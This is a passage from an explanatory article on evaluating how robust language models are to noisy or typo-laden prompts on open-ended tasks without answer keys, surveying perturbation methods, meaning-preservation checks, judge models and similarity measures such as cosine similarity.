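# Measuring how robust language models are to noisy prompts when there is no answer key

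## What is lost when there is no answer key

A large language model is a program that takes a text prompt and writes a text response. People type prompts in a hurry, on phones or in a second language, and paste in text with stray symbols. Researchers call the resulting errors and symbols input noise, and they call a model robust if this noise doesn't make its responses worse. Robustness matters to anyone who picks a model by its benchmark scores, because scores on clean prompts are a poor guide to the quality of its responses to noisy ones.

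To test robustness, an evaluator needs two versions of each request. The clean prompt is the original. The noisy prompt is the same request after a perturbation, which is any rule or procedure for adding disturbances, such as swapping two letters in every tenth word. The model under test answers both, giving a clean response and a noisy-prompt response. Calling the second one a "noisy response" would be misleading, because a model that receives "Wriet a Hawai travel paln" usually replies in well-spelled English. The evaluator checks whether the disturbances in the prompt made the response worse.

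For many tasks, robustness is easy to measure because somebody has fixed the correct answer in advance. That answer is the ground-truth label, and a benchmark's labels together make up its answer key. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) altered letters in a multiple-choice question about a logical fallacy so that it began "Which ov thr following fallacies". The options and the correct answer stayed the same. If a model picks the right letter for the clean prompt and a wrong letter for the noisy one, the evaluator can record a failure without making a subjective judgment.

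### Counting answers that turn wrong

Two formulas that evaluators were using by January 2024 turn these marks into numbers. The first has a name from security research, where an attacker picks the perturbation in order to make the model fail, but it works equally well for accidental typos:

attack success rate = (items right when clean but wrong when noisy) ÷ (items right when clean)

robustness score = noisy accuracy − attack success rate

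Noisy accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right with noisy prompts.

In an invented test of 100 questions, a model gets 80 right with clean prompts. With noisy prompts, 68 of those 80 stay right and 12 turn wrong, while 4 of the 20 it had missed turn right. Noisy accuracy is then 72 out of 100, or 0.72. The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 80 = 0.15, and the robustness score is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. Plain accuracy fell by only 8 points, although 16 answers changed between right and wrong, because the 4 gains offset 4 of the 12 losses.

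In a weaker model, this cancelling can hide the changes completely. Suppose a model that is close to guessing gets 50 questions right with or without the noise, but the noise turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Its accuracy stays the same, yet its attack success rate is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 and its robustness score is 0.10. The robustness score is also flawed, because it mixes steadiness with ability. On a test with 50 questions whose answer is "yes" and 50 whose answer is "no", a program that always prints "yes" has an attack success rate of zero and a robustness score of 0.50, not far below the 0.57 of the much more useful model above.

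Evaluators still use labels wherever they can, and labels let them report quite small effects. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests six models on French inputs. Heavy noise lowered their accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points overall, and keyboard typos, the most damaging kind of noise at that setting, lowered it by 0.89 to 4.02 points. A loss of 0.63 points is about six answers on a 1,000-question test. The paper also measured the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, two penalties that grow when a model puts too little probability on the correct answer. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their penalties did not necessarily rise less. Like accuracy, both penalties require labels.

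### A request with no label

The prompt "Write a Hawaii travel plan" has no single correct response. A week on Kauai would be acceptable, and so would four days in Honolulu with a toddler. A request like this, with many acceptable responses and no ground-truth label, is an open-ended task. Such requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort real user queries by whether they allow one valid response or several, and found 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. The sample included only short, good-quality English queries, so the ratio doesn't represent chatbot use as a whole, but it does show that label-based tests leave out much of what people ask for.

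Without an answer key, no plan can be marked right by matching it to a label, so the evaluator cannot count "items right when clean", the denominator of the attack success rate. The numerator, items "right when clean but wrong when noisy", cannot be counted either, because it requires checking both responses against the label. Noisy accuracy also requires labels, so it cannot be computed, and neither can the robustness score, which is one of these two quantities minus the other. The evaluator still has the clean and noisy prompts and the response to each.

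A more general definition of robustness also depends partly on labels. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as a weighted sum of three terms: the model's error on clean inputs, its error on disturbed inputs, and the distance between its outputs for the two. Both error terms contain a label, Y, so an evaluator without labels can't calculate them but can still try to measure the distance, which compares the outputs with each other.

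Even the distance between answers is harder to define for free text than for multiple choice. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) varied the structure of multiple-choice prompts, for instance by shuffling the answer options, and counted the share of questions on which at least two versions led the model to choose different answers. This count needs no labels. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, accuracy varied by less than 0.5%, while the chosen answer changed on more than half of the questions. But the count relies on a short list of options, which makes it obvious when two answers differ. Two travel plans almost never match word for word, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. The study left out free text partly because it would add another component, commonly a language model acting as judge, whose own validity and reliability are in doubt.

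### Staying the same and staying good

Without labels, robustness can mean invariance, where the response stays the same when noise is added to the prompt, or quality retention, where the response stays as good even if it changes. The two are equivalent on a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly when the prompt is clean, because an unchanged answer is still right and any other option is wrong. They are not equivalent for travel plans, because a noisy prompt can produce a different plan that is just as good.

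| Clean response | Noisy-prompt response | Invariance | Quality retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workable week on Maui | The same plan | Yes | Yes |
| A plan that has the traveller drive from Oahu to Maui | The same plan | Yes | Yes, at a low level |
| A workable week on Maui | An equally workable week on Kauai | No | Yes |
| A workable week on Maui | A list of Hawaiian dishes | No | No |

An evaluator who measured only invariance would pass the impossible drive between islands and fail the Kauai plan, even though few travellers would object to that plan. Ganesh and colleagues give a real example of a consistent but bad answer. When they asked about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how they ordered the options.

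Quality retention is closer to what users care about, but the plan with the impossible drive passes this test too, since a bad plan that stays equally bad has lost no quality. An evaluator therefore has to report how good the clean responses were, as well as how far the noisy-prompt responses fell below them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had a language model grade all the responses, and sorted the instructions into four groups by average grade and by how much the grades varied. They named the group with steady grades below the median "Consistent Mediocrity". Eleven quite different plans with equal grades would count as perfectly stable, so the method measures quality retention rather than invariance. The labels are also relative because the groups are divided at medians. A "mediocre"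 instruction scored worse than most others in the same collection, but its responses could still be good enough for a user.

### Two kinds of judge

People can assess that quality, but this is slow and costs money, so evaluators mostly use a judge, meaning any model that scores or compares responses. There are two kinds of judges.

A reward model is a model that people train on preferences to give a prompt and response a single number for quality. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the usual recipe, the training data pairs two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the model learns to predict which is which. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula that connects the scores to the preferences. If responses A and B to one prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

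probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score for a given prompt would not change the training objective. A score therefore has no natural zero, and this objective does not tie scores under one prompt to scores under another. This complicates robustness testing, where the evaluator may want to compare a response to a clean prompt with a response to a noisy one.

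The other kind of judge is an ordinary language model given written instructions on how to judge, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The evaluator gives the model the user's request and one or two responses, then asks for a grade or a verdict. The textbook reprints a well-known template for choosing the better of two answers or declaring a tie. It includes an instruction not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers, though a judge may still be influenced by them.

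### What authors mean by "open-ended"

The term "open-ended" has inconsistent meanings in this literature. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a reward-model test called TREvaL, reserves the term for questions with short factual answers, such as the date of Christmas. These usually have one correct answer, so an evaluator can measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues call requests with no unique answer "open questions". Jiang and colleagues call such requests "open-ended", and would presumably call the Christmas question closed.

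*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) defines "open-ended" more broadly, to include every information-seeking query, even "What is the capital of France?" It then divides the queries into factoid ones, which a single verifiable source can settle, and analytical ones, which call for comparison or judgment. Of its 3,077 hand-labelled queries, 1,162 are factoid, so more than a third of an "open-ended" dataset could have something close to an answer key.

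Other papers use "open-ended" to describe the form of the response. *LANTERN* applies it to generated text rather than a choice among options, but the prompts in its open-ended half contain instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly two answers with six asterisks between them. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, a language model rewrites the correct option as a full sentence, and the paper calls the result a "ground-truth open-ended answer". That phrase is a contradiction under the definition used for the travel plan. A claim that a model is robust "on open-ended tasks" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the responses were scored.

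### What can move a score

Suppose a judge gives the travel plan from the clean prompt 8 out of 10 and the plan from the noisy prompt 7. The typos may have caused the lower score, for example by leading the model to drop the budget or plan for the wrong island. But quality is less clear-cut than a label. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of many pairs of responses to open-ended queries, the raters often disagreed about which was better.

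The one-point difference may also be ordinary variation. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so it can write a different plan each time it receives the same clean prompt. Even with the randomness set to zero, commercial models can still give different results, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses per query from each of a range of models and found them strikingly alike in meaning, but one plan may still be a point better than another. The clean–clean baseline, which is the difference between two responses to the same clean prompt, shows how much responses vary without any typos.

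A score may also change because the judge grades differently. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models grade the same responses ten times with some randomness switched on. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent grade only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40 to 50%. Noise in the prompt can add to this variation if the judge also reads the prompt. Wang and colleagues give an example where the clean prompt asks for the meaning of "veronica" in English, and the response earns a reward score of 42.3. After a perturbation replaced the word "of" with "that", the model still explained that Veronica is a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", and also a surname. It left out only a doubtful remark about longer forms of the name, yet the score fell to 31.9. The drop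 may be due to the shorter answer or to the garbled prompt, which the reward model read alongside the response, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which.

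## Making prompts noisy without changing what they ask

In the Veronica example, the synonym tool that Wang and colleagues used replaced "of" with "that", which is not a synonym, but the question was still easy to understand. Their word-swapping did more damage. At its highest setting, it turned "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" into "veronica the is meaning of what in english?" A model that explained the word "what" would be giving a reasonable answer to the question it received, but that answer would look like a serious failure when compared with a response to the original question that described a female given name.

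When a task has no ground-truth label, a perturbation is safe only if it leaves the set of acceptable responses unchanged. For example, if the prompt asks for a travel plan, any plan that suits the clean prompt should suit the noisy one, and vice versa. If the noise changes the request, the evaluator can't tell a model that got confused from one that correctly followed a different request. With a label, the evaluator could check whether it still answers the noisy prompt and drop the prompt if it doesn't. Without one, only the prompt determines what counts as a good response, so the evaluator can't run this check.

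### Typos, swapped words and synonyms

TREvaL, the test by Wang and colleagues, perturbs prompts in three ways. It misspells words by inserting, deleting or replacing letters; it swaps nearby words; or it replaces words with synonyms. Each type of perturbation has three levels, which nominally disturb 10, 20 and 33% of the sentence. Swapping can change the meaning for a human reader, as Wang and colleagues' own example shows, although they state that none of the perturbations do.

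Random letter changes don't look much like human typing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a more realistic generator called MulTypo. The evaluator sets a rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. Within the word it favours later positions, and it makes one of four changes:

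- it replaces a letter with a neighbouring key
- it inserts an extra letter
- it deletes a letter
- it swaps two adjacent letters that a touch typist would type with different hands

After each typo it halves that word's chance of getting another, which spreads the errors out.

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in a set of sentences looked natural. Some typos came from MulTypo, a program that bases them on the keyboard layout. In English, people accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos, but only 4.8 out of 15 with random typos of the same four kinds. In Arabic, people did not find MulTypo's typos more natural than the random ones. Models also performed better with MulTypo's typos than with random ones, possibly because their training data contains similar mistakes. A test with random letter noise may therefore overstate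 how much real typos hurt performance.

MulTypo doesn't add typos to numbers, whether written as digits or words, because a changed number could change the correct answer. Names and places in an open-ended prompt may need the same protection. Zhao and colleagues also added typos only to the benchmark questions, not to the task instructions. That isn't possible with "Write a Hawaii travel plan", because the instruction is the whole prompt.

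### Pasted text, social-media style and rewriting

Noise also gets into prompts when people paste text from elsewhere. *TrustLLM* (2024), a broad benchmark of trustworthiness and the source of the Hawaii example, has 11 perturbation methods. Two add a web address, and two add formatting symbols from LaTeX, Markdown or HTML. Five introduce grammatical errors, misspellings or spaces inside words. Of the remaining two, one changes particular letters, such as "u" to "y", and the other replaces keywords "with similar alternatives". GPT-4 wrote 100 instructions and applied each method to all of them, making 1,200 prompts including the originals.

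Replacing keywords is risky because it can change what the prompt asks for. If "Hawaii" became "Tahiti", the user would need a different plan, so the model should change its response. Keyword replacement caused the largest average change in the responses. *TrustLLM* treats this as a weakness that developers should train models to overcome, but part of the change may be correct behaviour.

TrustGen, a later benchmark presented in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), has 14 types of perturbation in eight categories. Besides spelling mistakes, they include emojis, hashtags and mentions, capitals with spaces between them, and keywords or phrases in Chinese. A language model makes the changes in the last three categories, rewriting the prompt to add off-topic text, break the grammar or use obscure vocabulary. TrustGen uses KeyBERT, a program that picks out the key terms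 of a text, to decide where to put misspellings, emojis and spaced capitals. These changes therefore fall on the words that matter most to the request, whereas ordinary typing mistakes can occur anywhere.

| Set | Kinds of noise | Amount or placement | What adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREvaL | Misspellings, swapped words, synonyms | 10, 20 or 33% of the sentence | Random rules |
| TrustLLM | 11 methods, including typos, substitutions, web addresses and markup | Three, four or five typos in the misspelling methods | GPT-4 |
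| TrustGen | 14 types, from spelling mistakes to social-media style and digressions | Key terms, for several types | Rules for some types, a language model for others |
| MulTypo | Four kinds of keyboard error | 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words in the tests | Keyboard-based rules |

TrustGen tests language models on prompts that mix languages or contain off-topic text. It leaves out both kinds of noise for vision-language models, which read images along with text, because they changed the prompt's intent too much. Suppose a travel request wanders into a story about a cousin's wedding, and the model suggests wedding venues. The model may have lost track of the request, or it may have reasonably guessed that the user was planning a trip to the wedding.

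### Checking that two prompts ask the same thing

The most direct check is to have people read the prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added noise to existing benchmarks and asked three experts to compare samples of the noisy questions with the originals. The experts marked any case where the noise had removed information needed to reach the same correct answer. They agreed with each other on 89% of the judgments. But they could see the original questions, and people who know what a garbled sentence should say can easily read it that way. The test also requires a correct answer. For a travel request, which has no single correct answer, the reader would have to consider how the noise might have changed which plans fit the request.

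A language model can do this check on more prompts. Romanou and colleagues gave GPT-5 a sample of 2,400 questions with the four riskiest perturbations: typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words and split words. It found five failures and agreed with the human annotations 94% of the time. The failures came from damage to critical words or symbols, such as "greater than" or a "to" between two quantities. Open-ended prompts also depend on small words like these. "Flights to Maui" and "flights from Maui" call for different plans, and there are no answer options from which to tell which one the user meant.

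A model may also be too lenient when it judges whether two prompts ask the same thing. In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote 15 questions by hand in nine styles and asked GPT-4.1 how closely each rewrite matched the intent of the original. The averages ranged from 4.28 to 5.0 out of 5, and a style that encouraged fast, intuitive answers scored 4.94. Yet someone who wants a quick reaction may prefer a shorter response than someone who asks the plain question, so the two prompts can deserve different responses. Sotic and Kamps call the check imperfect. They also used GPT-4.1 to write and rate the responses, so one misreading could affect every stage.

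Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, takes less work. *ProTIP* (2024), a robustness test for image generators, discards noisy prompts whose embeddings are too far from the original, because changing even one character can completely alter the meaning. Romanou and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 is the maximum. But a high average can still include a few prompts whose meaning changed. The swapped Veronica question may also score high because it contains exactly the same words as the original.

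Another option is to hide the original and ask a person or a model to reconstruct it from the noisy prompt. If they succeed, the information is still there, and the evaluator has more reason to blame a poor response on the tested model. Hiding the original also keeps hindsight from making the noisy prompt seem clearer than it is. But a successful reconstruction may be a lucky guess. Many people would probably turn "veronica the is meaning of what in english?" back into the original question because such questions are common, even though the words allow another reading. Reconstruction also works poorly for paraphrases, because nobody can recover the exact wording and someone must again decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

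Any of these filters can make a model look more robust than it is, because the prompts it removes are often the noisiest. Evaluators should report how many prompts they removed and which perturbations produced them.

### How much noise is realistic

The stated strength of a perturbation can differ a lot from the damage it does. At TREvaL's 10% level, both swapping and synonym substitution left the Veronica question unchanged. At 33%, swapping moved four of its eight words. The misspelling percentages seem to refer to characters rather than words, since the 33% version inserted 14 letters into a 43-character question. Those letters damaged six of the eight words, and the resulting question began "wuhitatf isop the".

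Short prompts make this worse. At a rate of 10%, MulTypo's formula gives a four-word prompt 0.4 typos, which rounds to none. *TrustLLM*'s five misspellings could spoil most of the seven words in "Give me a travel plan to Hawaii", but would barely affect a full page. Unchanged prompts pull the average loss towards zero and make the model look robust. An evaluator should therefore count the words or characters that actually changed, and report unchanged prompts separately.

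In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) made multiple-choice legal questions very noisy by adding typos. They describe one printed sample as having a typo in every four words, but 6 of its first 13 words contain errors: "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements taht do nt apply." Some of the typos produce real words. For example, "On demand of Katrina" became "no demand fo Katrina". A spelling checker would not flag "no", and a reader who had not seen the original might think Katrina made no demand.

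By default, Romanou and colleagues give each word a 50% chance of a typo, a rate few people would reach even on a phone. MulTypo bases its kinds of error on research into typing but lets the evaluator choose the rate. A sample of real prompts from the people who will use the model would be the best guide to a realistic rate. Without one, the evaluator can test several rates and show how performance falls as typos increase. When Romanou and colleagues did this with two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos. Extra spaces or blank lines around the prompt had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks did more harm as more were added.

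Real prompts also combine several problems. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites questions in the English of beginners with eight different first languages, then adds MulTypo's typos. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rewriting alone lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 21 percentage points and heavy typos alone lowered it by 19. Together they lowered it by 27 points, less than the sum of 40, so an evaluator who tests each kind of noise separately can't add up the losses to get the combined effect. Some of the loss from rewriting may also reflect missing information, since exam questions are hard to state precisely in beginner's English.

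Missing information is an even greater problem for people who have no lawyer. Lou and Shin describe court filings in which such people leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Testing how models handle this is useful, but a prompt that omits a fact is a different request from one that includes it, so an evaluator should judge the response by what the user supplied.

### Which noise matters to recent models

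Romanou and colleagues compared 15 perturbations on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models they tested lost under seven of these perturbations when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Deleted function words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
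| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| An added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase with different syntax | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Typos and deleted function words hurt all four models. The effect of quotation marks varied much more across models. They lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point, but lowered the smaller Llama 3.1-8B's by almost 22. Quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt also changed the ranking of the open models more than any other perturbation, which an evaluator who tested only typos would have missed.

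Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, a language model's paraphrases are a poor substitute for the variety of human phrasing. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three kinds of word-level noise only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Each condition ran only once, so differences of about a point may be chance.

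These results come from questions with labels, and the pattern may be different for free writing. On HumanEval, a code-writing test, word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the noise into their code, for example writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". This is an exception, since noisy prompts usually get well-spelled responses. The harm also depends on the task. A stray space can break a program, but a copied typo in a travel plan would usually matter little unless it was in the name of a hotel.

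### When the model asks what the user meant

Sometimes the best response to a noisy prompt is a clarifying question. A model that received the swapped Veronica question could reasonably ask whether the user meant the name or the word "what". A judge that grades for a finished answer may give this response a low score, and the evaluator would then record the model's care as a loss of quality. Lou and Shin faced a similar problem on their multiple-choice test, where they gave credit only for correct answers even though they considered giving no answer better than giving a confident wrong one.

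The opposite policy, rewarding every clarifying question, would favour a model that asks about trivial typos. The meaning of "Wriet a Hawai travel paln" is clear, so a question would only waste the user's time. The evaluator can use the meaning checks to tell needless questions from useful ones. If readers can recover a single clear request from the noisy prompt, a clarifying question is a small loss of helpfulness. If they can't, the prompt has failed the check, and the evaluator should remove it from the main comparison or put it in a separate test of how models handle ambiguity.

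Such a test would be worthwhile because models often guess without telling the user. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in missing details 41.1% of the time. A model can also state its guess and carry on. GPT-4.1-nano began several legal answers with "Likely a typo...", although its instructions were to give only the answer. In a conversation, this lets the user correct a misreading without waiting for an extra turn.

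The evaluator can report how often the model responds with a clarifying question to clean prompts and to noisy ones, separately from quality. To score the final response as well, the evaluator can answer the question with the original request and let the model continue. The score then covers the help the user eventually gets, and the extra turn counts as a negative effect of the noise.

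## Comparing the two responses with each other

Once a noisy prompt has passed the meaning check, the evaluator has two responses to effectively the same request. The most direct way to use them is to compare them, either with a program that measures how similar the texts are or with a judge that decides which is better. Text similarity measures only invariance. A judge's comparison comes closer to measuring quality retention, provided the evaluator records which response the judge preferred.

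### Counting shared words

The simplest similarity measures count words or characters. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores meaning, so it can score a paraphrase lower than a sentence that describes a different plan. Suppose the clean response begins "Spend Monday at the beach", and Monday is the first day of the trip. "Relax by the sea on day one" means almost the same thing, but the only shared word is "the", so the index is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. "Spend Monday at the office" shares four of six words, so its index is 0.67.

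Measures that follow the order of characters have the same weakness. One of them, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) used it alongside the Jaccard index and two other measures to compare repeated responses to one prompt. It notes that order-based measures tend to give lower similarity scores to responses that say roughly the same thing in different words.

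BLEU and ROUGE, two older scores for translations and summaries, count the words and word sequences that two texts share, usually a model's text and a reference written by a person. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a ROUGE score to test models that summarise noisy articles. They warn that a drop in the score may partly reflect valid rewording. In a travel plan, where almost every sentence could be worded differently, rewording could account for most of the drop.

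### Cosine similarity

Comparing embeddings, as in the meaning check on prompts, reduces the dependence on exact wording. Texts with similar meanings should get lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare two lists a and b, which *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026) sets out in full, is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

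The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which often have hundreds of entries or more.

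*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic measures of similarity match human judgment. In the study, 2,976 people rated pairs of responses on a six-point scale. The responses came from three small open models, which answered each of 100 prompts ten times. The study compared the measures with the ratings using a rank correlation, where 1 means they put the pairs in the same order and 0 means no relationship. An embedding measure reached 0.75, BLEU 0.74 and ROUGE 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings of their individual words, reached 0.71.

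On these responses, embeddings were barely better than word counts. But the responses averaged only about 53 tokens, roughly 40 words, and half of the prompts were reading questions with short answers. On prompts from real chats, the correlations for each model ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the measure. Travel plans are longer and more varied than either kind of response, so none of these measures should replace human ratings of travel plans until it has been checked on them.

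### TrustLLM's test of 100 instructions

In January 2024, *TrustLLM* used cosine similarity to compare models' responses to clean and noisy prompts. Its AdvInstruction dataset contains the 100 instructions and 11 perturbations described earlier. For each of 16 models, the researchers embedded the responses to the clean and noisy versions of each prompt with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, then averaged the cosine similarities between them. They multiplied the results by 100, so identical responses would score 100.

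The averages ranged from 88.77 for Vicuna-7b to 97.64 for Llama2-70b. These models are now far behind the best, but the results still show a flaw in the method. The table lists five of the averages next to the same models' accuracy on noisy versions of four labelled tasks, which *TrustLLM* tested separately.

| Model | Similarity of responses to open-ended prompts | Accuracy on noisy labelled tasks |
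|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 97.64 | 67.4% |
| ChatGPT | 97.42 | 60.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 96.68 | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 96.36 | 74.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 88.77 | 50.3% |

GPT-4 scored below Llama2-7b on similarity, although it was 30 points more accurate on the noisy labelled tasks. This may be because Llama2-7b wrote more formulaic responses. A model can do well on this test by producing the same bland plan every time, and will lose points for varying its suggestions even if every suggestion is good.

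The scores may also be a poor measure of the effect of noise. GPT-4 averaged 96.56 with three typos, 96.38 with four and 96.56 with five. Its average stayed between 96.32 and 96.65 under every perturbation except keyword replacement, which can change the request. If typos were causing most of the shortfall from 100, more typos should have made it larger. Much of the shortfall may instead be the ordinary difference between two responses to the same request, which could be measured by comparing two responses to the same clean prompt.

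### Why the scores bunch near the top

The embedding model ada-002 rarely gives low similarity scores, so a similarity of 96% is less impressive than it sounds. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports a similarity of 0.70 between a sentence about a recession and one about tulips. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compares the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia". Their average similarity was about 0.85 with ada-002 and about 0.43 with OpenAI's newer embedding models.

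These are small informal tests, but they change how *TrustLLM*'s results look. If unrelated texts score 0.70, the usable scale runs from 0.70 to 1. Rescaling that range to 0–100 would put Llama2-70b at 92 and Vicuna-7b at 63, widening the gap between them from 9 points to about 30. If unrelated texts score 0.85, Vicuna-7b would fall to 25. Choosing between these scales requires knowing how similar ada-002 rates a good and a bad response to the same request, since both responses, unlike the unrelated texts, would be about Hawaii.

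*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) explains that embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers that point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts point roughly the same way. How narrow the range is depends on the model. Tacheny ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences, and the share of pairs that had a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the model. People rating the pairs on a scale from 0 to 1 gave 24.5% of them at least 0.8. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of up to 0.76 with some models but only about 0.2 with two others.

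The order of the pairs was much more reliable than the values. All six models ranked the pairs roughly as people did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.86. An evaluator can therefore use one embedding model to compare several language models, but shouldn't take a cut-off such as 0.8 from a study that used a different embedding model.

As a remedy, Tacheny also tested fitting a curve for each embedding model that converts its cosines to the human scale. Before the conversion, 29 to 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high, depending on the embedding model. Afterwards, 79 to 86% did. The converted scores did not match human ratings on datasets where raters had followed different instructions, so an evaluator comparing travel plans would need to collect human ratings for pairs of them.

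As in the meaning check, the average can be high despite a few bad cases. If 92 of 100 pairs score 0.99 and the other eight score 0.75, the average is 0.97, even though the noise may have badly affected eight responses. Evaluators should report the lowest scores as well as the average, and read the responses that received them.

### What similarity leaves out

The order of the two responses doesn't affect their cosine similarity, so the score can't show whether noise made the response better or worse. If the clean prompt produces an excellent plan and the noisy prompt a poor one, the score is the same as it would be with the two plans swapped. No choice of embedding model can fix this, because nothing in the formula represents quality.

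The measure can also penalise harmless variation. In *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*, Kersting, Vedala and colleagues (2024) made ten versions of a prompt by adding one to three invisible control characters to the end, then averaged the embeddings of the ten responses. Their score, γ, is the sine of the angle between that average and the embedding of the response to the original prompt. It is 0 when all the responses are identical.

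For "What is 2+2?", GPT-4 always answered "4", so γ was 0. For a question about the religion of Mary Queen of Scots, some responses said "a Roman Catholic" and others left out the "a", which gave a γ of 0.044. A maths problem with no determinate solution drew several different answers, all of them wrong, and γ was 0.151. Another question had an even higher γ although all of its answers were reasonable, so they looked less robust than the wrong ones. The scale is also compressed, since the maths problem's sine of 0.151 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine is so high partly because averaging the ten embeddings smooths out some of the differences.

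Similarity measures can also miss serious changes. Li and colleagues point out that a response may stay close to the clean one overall but change a medical condition, a number or the final conclusion. For example, changing the departure date in a travel plan might alter only two characters out of several thousand but would make the traveller miss the flight.

An evaluator can test a similarity measure for this weakness before relying on it. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for such measures, removes passages of text or inserts irrelevant ones, then checks whether the score falls in proportion to the amount changed. For travel plans, the evaluator could delete one day, then two, and see how far the score drops. The evaluator should also try changing small but important details, since the damage to a plan is not always proportional to the amount of text changed.

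### Newer consistency measures

Some newer methods deal with parts of this problem. Li and colleagues split the clean and noisy-prompt outputs into segments at punctuation marks, match segments that have similar embeddings, even if their order has changed, and measure how far each segment's meaning has drifted. Their score adds the average drift to a term that gives most weight to the worst segments. Suppose nine segments of a plan have a drift of 0.02 and one has a drift of 0.60. The average is only 0.078, but the second term is higher because it mostly reflects the worst segment. Li and colleagues use this score to train models, computing it with the help of a reference text. An evaluator could apply the same idea to finished responses, although a single wrong digit may still cause little drift in its segment.

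Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare sets of responses instead of single pairs. Their measure, C3, uses 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to prompts that begin with an extra sentence on the same topic. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They then measure how far apart the two sets are. In its squared form, the distance they use is

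distance² = average similarity within the clean set + average similarity within the noisy set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

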